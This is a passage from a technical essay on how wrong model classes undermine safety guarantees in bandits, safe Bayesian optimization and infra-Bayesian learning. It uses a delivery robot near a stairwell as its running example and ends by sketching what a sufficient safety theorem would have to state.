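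If the list became empty, a designer would presumably make the robot stop or let the mentor take every action from then on, which seems sensible. An empty list is at least easy to detect, but the robot that forgot the drop never gets one. The threshold alone can't empty a list, because at least one of N models always has a posterior of 1/N or more. If every model gives every possible observation some positive probability, the list never becomes empty, however wrong the models are.

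### What a wrong model costs in reward

The effect of misspecification is clearer when only reward is at stake. In a *linear bandit*, the learner describes each action by d features and models its expected reward as a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Suppose even the best weights give predictions that are off by up to ε for some actions. Tor Lattimore, Csaba Szepesvári and Gellért Weisz showed in 2020 that a learner can keep its regret over T rounds to the order of √(dT ln k) + εT√d, where k is the number of actions, apart from a logarithmic factor in the second term. The first term is the usual regret under realizability, and the second is the additional regret from misspecification, which grows in proportion to T.

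A learner can't get rid of the factor √d without trying nearly every action, as a construction by Simon Du, Sham Kakade, Ruosong Wang and Lin Yang shows. A space of many dimensions contains an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other. With 5,600 features, for example, a million actions can have feature vectors of length 1 that overlap pairwise by at most 0.1. Suppose one of these actions gives a reward of 0.1 and all the others give zero. A linear model whose weights are 0.1 times the rewarding action's features predicts 0.1 for that action and between −0.01 and 0.01 for every other, so it is accurate to within 0.01 everywhere. But because the other actions all give exactly zero, trying one of them rules out only that action, and the learner has to try half a million on average to find the one with the reward.

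The same construction can hide a danger. Suppose the special action has a 10 percent chance of sending the robot down the stairs and the other actions are harmless. A linear model can still predict the risk of every action to within one percentage point, but the robot can't find this model by testing harmless actions.

When actions affect later states, the problem can be worse. Du and colleagues proved that the number of episodes a learner needs can grow exponentially with the horizon H, even if a linear function of d features approximates the best attainable value of every action with an error of order √(H/d).

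### Data that the agent's own choices distort

In a *contextual bandit*, the learner receives some information before each choice. *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) gives an algorithm for this setting. Over T choices, its regret is the usual amount for a class that contains the true environment, plus T times a function of the mean squared error of the best model in the class.

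They also give an example with LinUCB, a standard algorithm that assumes rewards are linear. The learner sees a random number x between 0 and 1 and chooses between two options. Option 1 has an average reward of 1 if x is above one half and 0 otherwise, while option 2 always has an average reward of 0.5. The learner fits a straight line to the rewards of each option. The best line for option 1 is 1.5x − 0.25. It fits badly, but it crosses 0.5 exactly where x is one half, so a learner that uses it always makes the right choice.

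After a few hundred rounds, LinUCB had found lines close to the best ones, and its regret was small. But then it chose option 1 almost only when x was above one half, so nearly all new data about this option came from the region where its reward is 1. These data pulled the line away from the best one, and the regret per round started to rise again. In the extreme case, a line fitted only to data from the optimal policy would be flat at 1, so the learner would always choose option 1 and incur a regret of 0.25 points per round. Krishnamurthy and colleagues can construct cases in which the best model's error is arbitrarily small but LinUCB would still become confident in a bad policy.

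When the class does not contain the true environment, the model that best fits the data depends on where the agent has been. A cautious robot gathers data from safe places, and the best-fitting model may be badly wrong about the rest of the building.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues solve the problem by choosing actions at random in a fixed share of the rounds and accepting only models that fit the data from those rounds. This is a good solution for a website that recommends articles, but the robot has to avoid random actions near a stairwell.

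### Assuming nothing about the world

Another response to misspecification is to assume nothing about the environment and aim only to match the best policy in some class. Theorists call this *agnostic* learning. It works for ordinary prediction from examples, although the computation can be intractable even for classes that are easy to learn when they contain the true function.

In reinforcement learning, agnostic guarantees are often exponential in the horizon. The blog post *An Incomplete Theory for RL* describes the standard example, a tree of left and right turns with a reward hidden at the end of one branch. With 30 turns, the tree has about a billion branches. The class of fixed sequences of turns has only 30 bits of complexity, but each episode tests a single branch, so the learner may need on the order of a billion episodes to find the reward.

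Realizability alone wouldn't help in this tree. It does help under a further condition called *coverability*, which holds if some single distribution over states gives enough probability to everything the policies in the class can reach. If the class of models also contains the truth, the number of episodes the learner needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. Agnostic learners can't match this. According to the same post, recent work proves that no agnostic method is efficient for arbitrary policy classes, even if the learner can start episodes from such a distribution. The proof relies on the best policy being missing from the class, and whether the learner could succeed if the class contained it is still an open question. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak still described agnostic reinforcement learning as "usually statistically intractable", with good results only for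 very simple problems.

All of this assumes that somebody resets the environment after each episode. The two-door building example shows that without resets, agnostic learning is impossible even for a class of two policies, "always push left" and "always push right".

### A constant loss and a constant risk

When regret measures lost reward, a term proportional to T is often acceptable. If misspecification lowers the robot's reward by 0.001 points per step out of a possible 1, the robot loses 0.1 percent of the possible reward, whether it runs for a thousand steps or a million. If the designer can accept that loss, a better model class is unnecessary.

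If misspecification instead makes the robot accept a 0.001 risk of falling down the stairs at each step, it stays upstairs for about 1,000 steps on average. Over a million steps, it loses about 99.9 percent of its reward. The error per step is the same number in both cases, but a fall eliminates the reward from every later step rather than reducing the reward from a single step.

More data can reduce an agent's uncertainty about the slip probability on a landing, but not the distance from the truth to the nearest model in the class. Under the earlier bound Hζ, the designer would need a class whose error falls in proportion to 1/H to keep the total added risk constant as the horizon H grows. A theorem that only limits the loss to a small constant per step gives no guarantee against irreversible harm once the horizon exceeds the inverse of that constant.

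### Safe tuning with the wrong smoothness

Safe Bayesian optimization provides some of the most direct evidence of what happens when a safety assumption is false. The algorithm tunes a machine's settings, such as those of a robot's controller, by trying them on the machine. Each trial gives a noisy score, and every setting it tries must have a true score above a safety threshold.

The best-known algorithm is SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. It models the score as a Gaussian process with an error band and only tries settings whose score would be safe even at the lower edge of the band. The width of the band depends on B, an assumed upper limit on the norm of the true score function. If the true norm is larger than B, the band may be too narrow, and the algorithm may classify dangerous settings as safe.

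Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested this on 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10. They ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times per function, with 20 trials in each run and a permitted failure probability of 1 percent. One version set the band at two standard deviations on either side instead of calculating its width. Earlier implementations had also used fixed widths, which means the theoretical guarantee no longer holds.

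| Version | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed width of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO (uses a slope limit) | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

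With B = 2.5, the average violation rate was below the permitted 1 percent. But the guarantee should hold for each function separately, and for the worst function the rate was more than 13 times that limit. Someone who tested the algorithm on a few typical functions could easily have missed this.

Setting B very high is not a good solution either. With B at twice the correct value, about two thirds of the runs never began exploring, because the band was too wide to show any new setting was safe. Even with the correct B, this happened in 30 percent of runs.

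The kernel can also be wrong. Its *length scale* controls how far apart two settings can be and still have similar scores. In another test, Fiedler and colleagues set it to four times the correct value, which amounts to assuming the function is much smoother than it is. They report violations in 12.57 percent of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs for the worst function. One of these numbers must be wrong, since the worst function can't have a lower rate than the average, but both are far above 1 percent. Using a different type of kernel with the correct length scale made almost no difference.

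### Why data can't supply the bound

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) explain in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that a finite set of measurements in general gives only a lower limit on the norm. Many functions pass through the same points, and the smoothest of them has the smallest norm. The true function might dip sharply between two measured points, which would give it a much larger norm without changing the data. A dip below the safety threshold is the continuous version of the drop in the loading bay.

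Making the class richer doesn't remove the problem. With many popular kernels, the class contains functions arbitrarily close to any continuous function. As Fiedler and colleagues point out, assuming that the class contains the true function itself is much stronger, and the algorithm also needs a value for B, the bound on that function's norm. A very close approximation to a jagged function may have an enormous norm.

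The norm also tends to be largest at the border between safe and unsafe settings, where it matters most. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, give the example of a system that multiplies its distance from a resting point by a factor *a* at every step. After 100,000 steps, a factor of 0.9999 has reduced the distance to almost nothing, whereas a factor of 1.0001 has made it about 22,000 times larger. A tiny change in *a* at the border therefore causes a huge change in the score.

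*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms like SafeOpt are safe in practice while their safety depends on a known norm bound. A review from September 2026, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, still lists the norm bound and the choice of kernel as requirements and mentions reports of safety violations caused by wrong kernel settings. The problem also arises in safe reinforcement learning. Vignola and colleagues, whose method also needs a known norm bound, note that no policy can be certified as safe without some prior knowledge.

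### Proposed repairs

Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO, the last version in the table. It replaces the norm bound with a limit L on how steeply the score can change and a limit E on the size of the measurement noise. For example, if a setting has a measured score of 3, E is 0.2, L is 4 and the safety threshold is 1, every setting within a distance of 0.45 is safe, because 3 − 0.2 − 4 × 0.45 = 1. This is certain if both limits are correct. The Gaussian process only chooses among the safe settings, so a wrong kernel can waste time but can't cause a safety violation.

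An engineer can interpret a limit on steepness, L, much more easily than a norm. But in the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10 percent, so the assumption was guaranteed to hold. Someone with a new machine would have to know L in advance, because estimating it requires trials that must already be safe. LoSBO also comes with no guarantee of finding the best setting it could safely reach, although it did well in the tests.

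Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm but estimate an upper limit for it from data. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements and chooses a limit high enough to cover the norms of most of them. The limit was too low for only two of 200 test functions, well within the permitted 10 percent. They also tuned controllers in six simulated tasks after changing the conditions, for instance by adding wind to a lunar landing. SafeOpt with a low B often violated the safety limit, causing crashes in the landing task. With a high B, it mostly explored very little or stopped early. The new algorithm stayed safe and improved performance in all six tasks, and safely tuned a real pendulum over 30 trials.

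The guarantee for this method assumes that the true function's norm is drawn at random from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the true distribution and that the assumption amounts to choosing a prior. The method therefore replaces an assumed bound on the norm with an assumed prior, which is easier to combine with data but no easier to verify. The tests also favored the method, because the 200 test functions were built in much the same way as the generated ones.

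Wenzel and colleagues measure a function on finer and finer grids and extrapolate the growth of its estimated norm. For one sine function with a true norm of 21.192, their two methods gave 21.190 and 21.288. The second method is meant to give an upper bound, and in the cases where they knew the true norm, it fell short only once, by less than 0.002 percent. But both methods need noise-free measurements everywhere on a dense grid, and it must be safe to take them. That makes them useful for checking a fast approximation to an existing controller, but not for a robot exploring an unknown building.

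Some researchers have tried enlarging the class over time. Tokmak and colleagues describe a method from 2019 that gradually raises the norm bound and shortens the length scale, so that the class must eventually contain the true function. The method doesn't guarantee when that happens, or that exploration is safe before then. Others accept some violations. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) points out that SafeOpt needs a correct model because it aims for a violation rate of zero, and proposes methods that work with a chosen target rate. A rate of 5 percent may be fine if a violation only means a bad trial, but a violation that destroys the robot ends exploration the first time it happens.

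*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains what remains of its guarantee when the class is wrong. If the kernel is not expressive enough, the guarantee holds for the best approximation of the true dynamics within the class. This offers little protection if that approximation has a floor in the loading bay where the true environment has none.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) gives a more useful condition. An agent with a wrong model stays safe as long as the model is pessimistic, meaning that its worst-case prediction for every state and action is at least as bad as what would really happen. At the door to the loading bay, model 2 meets this condition and model 1 does not, even though model 2 is worse at predicting the traffic. But log loss on routine data doesn't measure whether a model is pessimistic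 about the door, and the robot can't test this without pushing the door.

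## Models that describe only part of the environment

The robot stopped accounting for the drop behind the loading bay because each of its models had to assign probabilities to corridor traffic, and the model with the drop predicted the traffic slightly less well. A model could instead include a drop behind the door and make no prediction about traffic. The real building would then only have to match what the model specifies.

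This is the idea behind *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020. Its simplest case is the *robust bandit*, which Kosoy first called an imprecise bandit.

### Competing with a guarantee

In this theory, a model assigns to each action a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions over what may happen next. Each time the agent acts, an adversary picks a distribution from the set and may base the choice on everything that has happened so far. The adversary stands for whatever is too hard to model and need not be a real opponent. "Convex" means the set contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means it contains its own boundary. Adding the mixtures and the boundary to a set doesn't change its worst case, so assuming both conditions loses no generality.

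An agent with a credal set can value bets in ways that an agent with a single prior cannot. Suppose an urn holds 100 red and black balls, between 40 and 60 of them red, and a ticket pays $100 if the next ball drawn is red. An agent that values each bet by its worst case values this ticket at $40 and a matching ticket on black at $40. A Bayesian's values for the two tickets would have to add up to $100. Kosoy (2024) notes in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that people also tend to pay less for a bet on an urn of unknown composition than for one on an urn they know to be half red.

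Suppose the robot sends parcels by one of several routes and earns 1 point for each parcel that arrives. One model specifies only that a parcel sent across the courtyard has at least a 90 percent chance of arriving, whatever happened to earlier parcels. The model's credal set for this route contains every arrival probability from 0.9 to 1. The *worst-case value* of an action is the lowest expected reward under any distribution in its credal set, so the courtyard route has a worst-case value of 0.9. Regret over T rounds is T times the highest worst-case value of any action, minus the agent's expected total reward. If no other route has a higher worst-case value, the robot's regret is measured against 900 points for every 1,000 parcels.

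This regret is easier to keep low than ordinary regret. If a parcel sent across the courtyard really has a 97 percent chance of arriving, a robot that delivers 920 out of 1,000 has no regret, although it could have delivered about 970. But the class may also contain the model "at least 97 percent", which is correct too. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an agent with low regret for every model in the class must come close to the best guarantee that any correct model gives.

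### Why a partial model is easier to get right

Appel and Kosoy argue that an exact description of the physical world would need an astronomically large set of states, whereas a correct partial description may be short. Their example is a household robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of its own movements and the objects it handles. Nobody can give such probabilities for the people in the house, who may also change their behavior because of what the robot did last week. A partial model can let the adversary choose how the people behave, which also avoids the grain of truth problem for that part of the environment.

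They also criticize the usual approach to misspecification, which adds a penalty proportional to the distance between the truth and the nearest model. That approach normally requires a model that is nearly right in every state, but real approximations tend to work in some regions and fail in others. A partial model can describe a building's corridor exactly while leaving its basement unspecified.

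The forum post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of an agent that sees one symbol at positions divisible by a square larger than 1 (4, 8, 9, 12 and so on) and another symbol everywhere else. No ordinary model with finitely many states predicts this sequence. But a finite partial model can correctly specify the symbol at every multiple of 4 or 9 and leave the rest open. These positions make up a third of all positions and about 85 percent of those where the first symbol appears.

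### Square-root regret for equations

Kosoy's theorem for imprecise bandits covers models that consist of linear equations. In one example, a program sets the traffic lights in a small town every day. The residents of one neighborhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and their total number of trips has a fixed but unknown average. The split between the two depends on the weather, the films and the lights, so the model does not specify it. Traffic on a third road has its own unknown average. The reward is higher when drivers spend less time at red lights.

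The usual theory of bandits doesn't apply because the outcomes have no fixed distribution. The theory of linear adversarial bandits doesn't apply either, since drivers might abruptly change their habits when a red light gets slightly longer. But the regret of Kosoy's algorithm grows only as √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

The bound in this example grows with the number of unknown parameters, the number of equations in each model, and two quantities that describe the geometry of the credal sets. It does not depend on the size of the class or of the set of actions, both of which are uncountable. One of the two geometric quantities, S, is small when the solutions of the equations only graze the edge of the possible outcomes. The bound grows as 1/S, and Kosoy proves that some dependence on S is unavoidable.

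A model in this class can specify that the trips average exactly some number, but not at least some number. This restriction matters because, as Kosoy shows, regret can grow at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)) for a family of models that comes close to pure inequalities in D dimensions. For D = 21, that is T^0.9.

"At least 90 percent of parcels arrive" is an inequality, so the theorem doesn't cover the delivery robot. Kosoy and Pathak note, however, that an algorithm for adversarial bandits is enough if the number of routes is finite. Such an algorithm does almost as well as the best single route would have done, and the best route delivers at least 90 percent if any route guarantees that. For K routes and T parcels, the regret is of order √(KT). With ten routes and a million parcels, this is about 3,200 parcels, or 0.3 percent, ignoring constants and logarithms.

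### How the size of the class enters

Appel and Kosoy ask which classes of partial models an agent can learn. Their answer uses the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary models. The agent has a forecast of what each action would lead to, and it sets the probabilities with which it will choose its next action. Some models agree with the forecast, to within a tolerance ε, on the actions the agent is likely to take, so its observations will hardly distinguish them from the forecast. The coefficient is the largest regret the agent risks if one of these models is correct, when it sets the probabilities to make that regret as small as possible. If the coefficient is small, the agent can always either keep its regret low or learn something.

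In the robust version, a forecast agrees with a partial model if it is close to at least one distribution that the model allows. Appel and Kosoy also replace the sharp cutoff at ε with a gradual one. They prove that with rewards between 0 and 1, regret over T rounds is at most 2T times this coefficient, plus smaller terms that grow roughly as √T. For N models, ε is √(ln(2N/δ)/T), where δ is a small probability of failure that the designer chooses.

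The tolerance therefore depends on the number of models only through its logarithm. If the coefficient equals ε, T is a million and δ is 0.001, the bound on regret is about 16,600 points for a million models and 38,200 points for 10^100 models. Kosoy's bound for the delegating agent grows with a power of N, so it would be too large to be useful for 10^100 models.

But the coefficient also depends on the class. Suppose one of a million actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. The class has one model for each possible location of the reward, so ln N is less than 14. Whatever probabilities the agent assigns to the actions, at least one action has a probability of at most one in a million. The model with the reward at that action is almost indistinguishable from a forecast of no reward anywhere. At the same T and δ, the coefficient is at its maximum of 1, and the bound is vacuous.

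The lower bound doesn't match the upper one. If the coefficient shrinks as √ε, for example, the upper bound on regret grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as T^(1/2). Together, the bounds still show that some algorithm can keep regret below T^c for a fixed c < 1 if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and the agent can produce good enough forecasts. No algorithm can do this if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε.

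For a finite class, the forecasts come from an imaginary betting market. Each model has a bettor, who bets against the market's forecast whenever that forecast contradicts the model. Another bettor profits if the forecasts overestimate the reward. The bettor with a correct model profits on average from forecasts that contradict the model, but the total amount of money is fixed, so these contradictions can't go on for long.

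This market fixes the problem of the forgotten drop. A bettor whose model allows the current forecast keeps the same amount of money whatever happens next. If a model includes the drop but makes no predictions about corridor traffic, its bettor loses nothing over 77 minutes of traffic, or over a year of it. This still requires someone to have put that model on the list.

### Thickening a finite list

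In the same paper, Appel and Kosoy handle infinite classes with a finite cover, but they thicken every model in the cover by adding all distributions within a set distance. At least one of the thickened models is then correct, whereas the nearest model in an ordinary cover is only close to the truth.

For a single landing, ten models are enough. The first allows any slip probability from 0 to 0.1, the second allows any from 0.1 to 0.2, and so on up to 1. If the slip probability is constant, at least one model must be correct, and it stays correct even if the probability drifts within its interval. This is probably the best argument that a finite list can be realistic, because the list no longer has to contain the exact slip probability.

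Thickening the models replaces the error with vagueness, though, which can be just as harmful over a long horizon. The earlier cover rounded a 10^(−4) chance of falling per step down to zero, while a thickened model would allow any chance up to 10^(−4). The thickened model is correct, but over 10^5 steps its guarantee is close to worthless, because it can't rule out that a fall is almost certain. The designer would have to make the intervals narrower as the horizon grows.

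*Robust Markov decision processes* (robust MDPs) are an older way to use sets of distributions. A robust MDP has states like an ordinary MDP, but for each state and action it gives a set of possible distributions for the next state. If the sets are known, an agent can plan for the worst case, including near a trap, but learning the sets is harder. According to Appel and Kosoy, most work on learning them assumes that each set is a ball around a known kind of center and that the agent trains in an environment where the centers are exactly right, such as a simulator. They drop both assumptions and prove a regret bound of order H√(S³AT) for S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps. Again ignoring constants and logarithms, with 10 states, 5 actions, 100 steps and at most 1 guaranteed point per episode, the bound on average regret falls to 0.1 after about 5 billion episodes, and the environment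 has to be reset after each one.

### When the computation is fast

Appel and Kosoy measure how much experience an agent needs, not how long it must compute. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first algorithm with √T regret that also runs in polynomial time for a large class of robust bandits. The algorithm requires that the set of actions and the set of outcomes each be a ball, that the reward be linear in both the action and the outcome, and that each model consist of linear equations for the average outcome. The quantity S must also stay above a known minimum.

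Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that roughly describes which average outcomes the adversary has shown it can produce with which actions. It picks the action with the best worst case, using a penalty to treat outcomes far outside the ellipsoid as unlikely threats. It repeats this action until the average outcome strays too far from the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid and picks again. Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the ellipsoid's size. This measure can't grow beyond a power of T, so the number of enlargements is only of order log T. Between enlargements, the agent earns nearly what the correct model guarantees.

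Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak show that a learner for this case could solve the maximum-cut problem, which is to split the nodes of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. They build a model whose best guaranteed reward is proportional to the square root of the largest possible number of links between the groups. A polynomial-time learner with regret below T raised to a fixed power less than 1 would then give fast randomized algorithms for every problem in NP, and few complexity theorists believe such algorithms exist.

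The same happens if the actions fill a cube instead of a ball, or if the equations may depend on the action in a slightly more complicated way. In these cases, finding the best action is hard even when the agent knows the correct model. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where planning is easy but learning is still hard. A finite list of outcomes is standard in much of reinforcement learning, so the fast algorithm covers a rather special case. The problem does remain easy when there are only a few actions.

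### Correct but vague

Partial models weaken the realizability assumption but don't remove it, because the class must still contain a correct model. Including a model that allows every outcome trivially ensures this, but that model guarantees only the lowest possible reward, so no policy has any regret against it. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) discusses a related objection, that expressing ignorance through sets can make it impossible to learn anything from data, and favors sets that express less than complete ignorance.

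The landing that the cleaners wax once a week shows how a reasonable model can become too vague. A model with a single credal set for all crossings must allow for the 0.9 slip probability on waxing day, so it guarantees only a 10 percent chance of a safe crossing, even though 86 percent of crossings are safe over the week. It can't use a limit of 14 percent on the average slip rate instead, because the set must contain the distribution for every crossing. A designer could treat each week as one round, but would need to know that a week is the right period. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* considers models that limit the average loss and finds that any fixed period can fail if the bad stretches keep getting longer.

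An experiment by Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) gives some idea of how much reward an agent loses by being cautious. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, they tested an agent on a bandit with two arms that give 1 point with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of making the agent lose 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent put ordinary probabilities on which arm was more likely to give a point, but assumed the worst about whether the world was risky.

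When 99 percent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe in 4 percent of runs, exactly as well as a Bayesian agent with the correct prior did. A Bayesian agent that gave risky worlds a prior probability of only 1 percent had a catastrophe in 65 percent of runs. When 99 percent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6 points, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. This implies that the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm on 99 of 100 steps.

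The advantage appeared when the Bayesian prior was badly wrong, and it came with much worse performance in safe worlds. Both agents had the true world among their hypotheses, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the model class omits it. Aryal and colleagues call the task a "trap bandit", but the agent continues after losing 1,000 points, so nothing in the task is irreversible.

### Better than the worst case

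An agent with low regret can also behave badly when things go well. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, but whose models allow everything else to go as badly as possible. If the rain stops and the agent finds a coin, its reward may already exceed the guarantee, and the regret bound then no longer rules out touching the stove.

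A defender of the theory replied in the comments that a natural algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible model made this look worthwhile. That seems right for most algorithms one would build, but it depends on the algorithm and doesn't follow from the theorem. The defender then proposed a stricter standard to rule this behavior out, but withdrew it because two partial models can both be correct and still call for different policies. The tentative conclusion in the thread was that an agent with a rich enough class may have to touch the stove now and then because doing so could always help in some unforeseen way, which is the same reason the asymptotically optimal agent went down the stairs.

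### No guarantee for traps without resets

None of these results covers irreversible harm in an environment without resets. In a bandit, the agent's actions don't affect which actions are available later. Kosoy leaves the extension to environments with a lasting state for future work. Appel and Kosoy allow states, but only within episodes.

The forum post describes one result by Kosoy that doesn't rely on resets, for partial models with finitely many states. It requires that the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever the adversary does. This is again the recoverability assumption, which excludes the stairwell. The post states explicitly that infra-Bayesianism doesn't try to solve the problem of traps.

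Partial models can't remove the difficulty in the two-door building either. An ordinary model is a partial model whose credal sets each contain a single distribution. The two original models therefore form a class of partial models, and the same lower bound on regret applies.

The algorithms consider the worst case only within each model, which isn't enough to make them cautious. When choosing between models, Kosoy's algorithm follows the one that guarantees the most reward, and repeats that model's best action until the data contradict the model. Each model of the two-door building guarantees 1 point per step through the door it marks as safe, so the robot would pick one of the two doors and push it.

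## What a sufficient theorem would have to say

To call the delivery robot safe near a real stairwell, a designer would need a theorem that covers buildings none of the robot's models describes exactly. No existing theorem covers such buildings, but the one needed is not hard to state.

### The target

Let d(μ, 𝓜) be the distance from the true environment μ to the nearest model in the class 𝓜. Each step has some probability of taking the robot into a trap, given everything that has happened so far. Let R be the sum of these probabilities over the H steps of the robot's run, and let R₀ be the probability that the mentor would enter a trap when doing the whole job alone. The target theorem says that for every environment μ with d(μ, 𝓜) ≤ ε, with probability at least 1−δ,

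R ≤ R₀ + f(ε, H),

and the robot asks for help at most Q times. Q must grow more slowly than H, and no faster than ln N, or than ln(1/w) if w is the prior weight of the nearest model.

The probability that the robot falls while its running total R is within the limit is at most R₀ + f, and the probability that it falls after the total exceeds the limit is at most δ. Its overall chance of falling is therefore at most R₀ + f + δ. If f and δ are both 0.5 percent, the robot is at most one percentage point more dangerous than its mentor.

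The words "for every environment" matter because a robot that is safe in 999 buildings and certain to fall in the thousandth has an average risk of only 0.1 percent. The limit on Q matters because a robot that always asks for help does no more harm than its mentor. (A robot that never leaves its charger satisfies the whole theorem, so a useful version would also need a lower limit on reward.)

The demand for ln N can't be met for every class. In the corridor with a hundred doors, a robot that must not fall needs up to 99 questions, so the theorem has to assume some structure that lets one answer settle many cases. Ebtekar and Cohen's limit on safety overrides, L·ln(1/w)/(1−γ), also grows with the number of doors despite its logarithm, because L has to double with every bit it takes to describe the event. Picking out one door in a hundred takes almost seven bits, so L has to be about a hundred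 times as large as for a single door.

### A distance that notices rare traps

Suppose ε is the average KL divergence per step between the truth and the model, measured while the robot works. Over H steps, the divergences add up to Hε, so by Pinsker's inequality the model's probability of a fall differs from the true probability by at most √(Hε/2). For a robot that takes one step per second for a year, this bound is below 1 percent only if ε is below about 6×10^(−12) nats. Rounding a slip probability from 0.137 to 0.14 already produces a KL divergence of 4×10^(−5) nats.

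This average also leaves out any door the robot has not pushed, such as the one to the loading bay, so the distance has to cover every action the robot might take.

The worst-case total variation distance does cover them, and the coupling argument then gives f = Hε. But it also counts harmless errors, so a model that forecasts corridor traffic badly can be as far from the truth as one that omits a stairwell.

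It would be better to compare only the predicted danger, as a ratio. A model is within ε of the truth, in this sense, if after any history no action is more than e^ε times as likely to lead into a trap as the model predicts. A model that assigns zero probability to a real trap is then infinitely far from the truth, however rare the trap is. The robot can keep a running total of the predicted risk of its own actions, and hand over to the mentor when the next action would push the total above a budget b. The real total risk of those actions is then at most e^ε·b, however long the robot runs. With a budget of 0.5 percent and a model that understates every danger by at most a factor of two, the real total is at most 1 percent.

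The robot doesn't know which model is the nearest, so it has to estimate each action's risk as the highest that any plausible model assigns to it. When the class contains the true model, Bengio and colleagues' bound holds at every step simultaneously with probability at least 1−δ, so the robot can add these estimates up.

But the 0.5 percent budget is tight. Spread over a year of one-second steps, it allows only 1.6×10^(−10) per step. A model that assigns slightly more danger than that to every step would send the robot back to its mentor almost at once.

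### The whole deployment, with nobody to carry the robot back

If f grows with H, it has to be small for the H of the entire deployment, counting every copy of the robot. For example, if each robot has a one-in-a-million risk of falling per day, a thousand robots running for a year have a 31 percent chance of at least one fall.

Resets also hide failures that would happen just after an episode ends. A theorem about episodes of 100 steps still holds if the robot is rolling towards the stairs with a flat battery at step 100, as long as it hasn't reached them. Somebody then carries it back to the start. Without that reset, the robot would fall at step 101, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

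Without resets, a safe action must guarantee that another safe action will be available at the next step. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* includes this requirement in its definition of a *feasible zone*, which is a set of state-action pairs. Every state in the zone must be permitted, and every next state possible under the model must also have an action in the zone. A robot that stays in the zone therefore always has a safe action left. Being on the ramp with a flat battery would be outside the zone, because no action there stops the robot.

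### Knowing the distance in advance

A theorem about environments within ε is no use to a designer who can't tell whether the building is one of them. Testing is a poor way to find out. To show with 95 percent confidence that an event has a probability below 3×10^(−10) per step, the robot would need to take about 10^10 steps under constant conditions without the event occurring, which would take around 300 years at one step per second.

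So the limit on ε has to come from other knowledge. The feasible-zone paper suggests using plausible ranges for physical quantities such as mass and friction when engineers understand the machine, and a statistical model calibrated on recorded data when they don't. Vignola and colleagues likewise let their norm bound B represent the gap between a simulator and reality, provided someone can supply a meaningful limit on it.

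*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* needs a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how much the next state can change when the current state and action change a little. Some such limit is unavoidable: the paper proves that the largest feasible zone under a model can grow only if measurements inside the zone rule out some prediction outside it, and argues that ruling one out this way requires some form of continuity. It proposes estimating the constant from data by taking the steepest slope in each of many random samples and fitting an extreme-value distribution to the results. This works only if the steepest places resemble the ones in the data. The paper also advises starting with an overestimate and lowering it until a reasonable solution appears, without going below the true value, but a designer who doesn't know the true value can't tell when to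 stop.

### The mentor's share of the risk

A mentor who never falls when working alone may still fall after taking over from the robot. Suppose the robot asks for help halfway down the ramp, carrying a heavy load at a speed the mentor would never have chosen. We can't tell from the mentor's own record whether the mentor would fall from there.

If the mentor fails with probability at most κ after each request, Q requests increase the risk by at most Qκ. Kosoy's bound for ten models allows up to 61,000 expected requests, so κ must be below about 1.6×10^(−7) to keep this increase below 1 percent. Kosoy avoids the problem by assuming that the mentor acts safely in every state, including states that a sensible person would never enter.

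Plaut and colleagues' approach would let a theorem assume less about the mentor, because their agent's states stay statistically close to the mentor's. If the total variation distance between the two state distributions is at most 1 percent, then at any given step the agent has at most a 1 percent chance of being somewhere the mentor would never have gone. The mentor then has to be reliable mainly in familiar places.

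### Wrong in the safe direction

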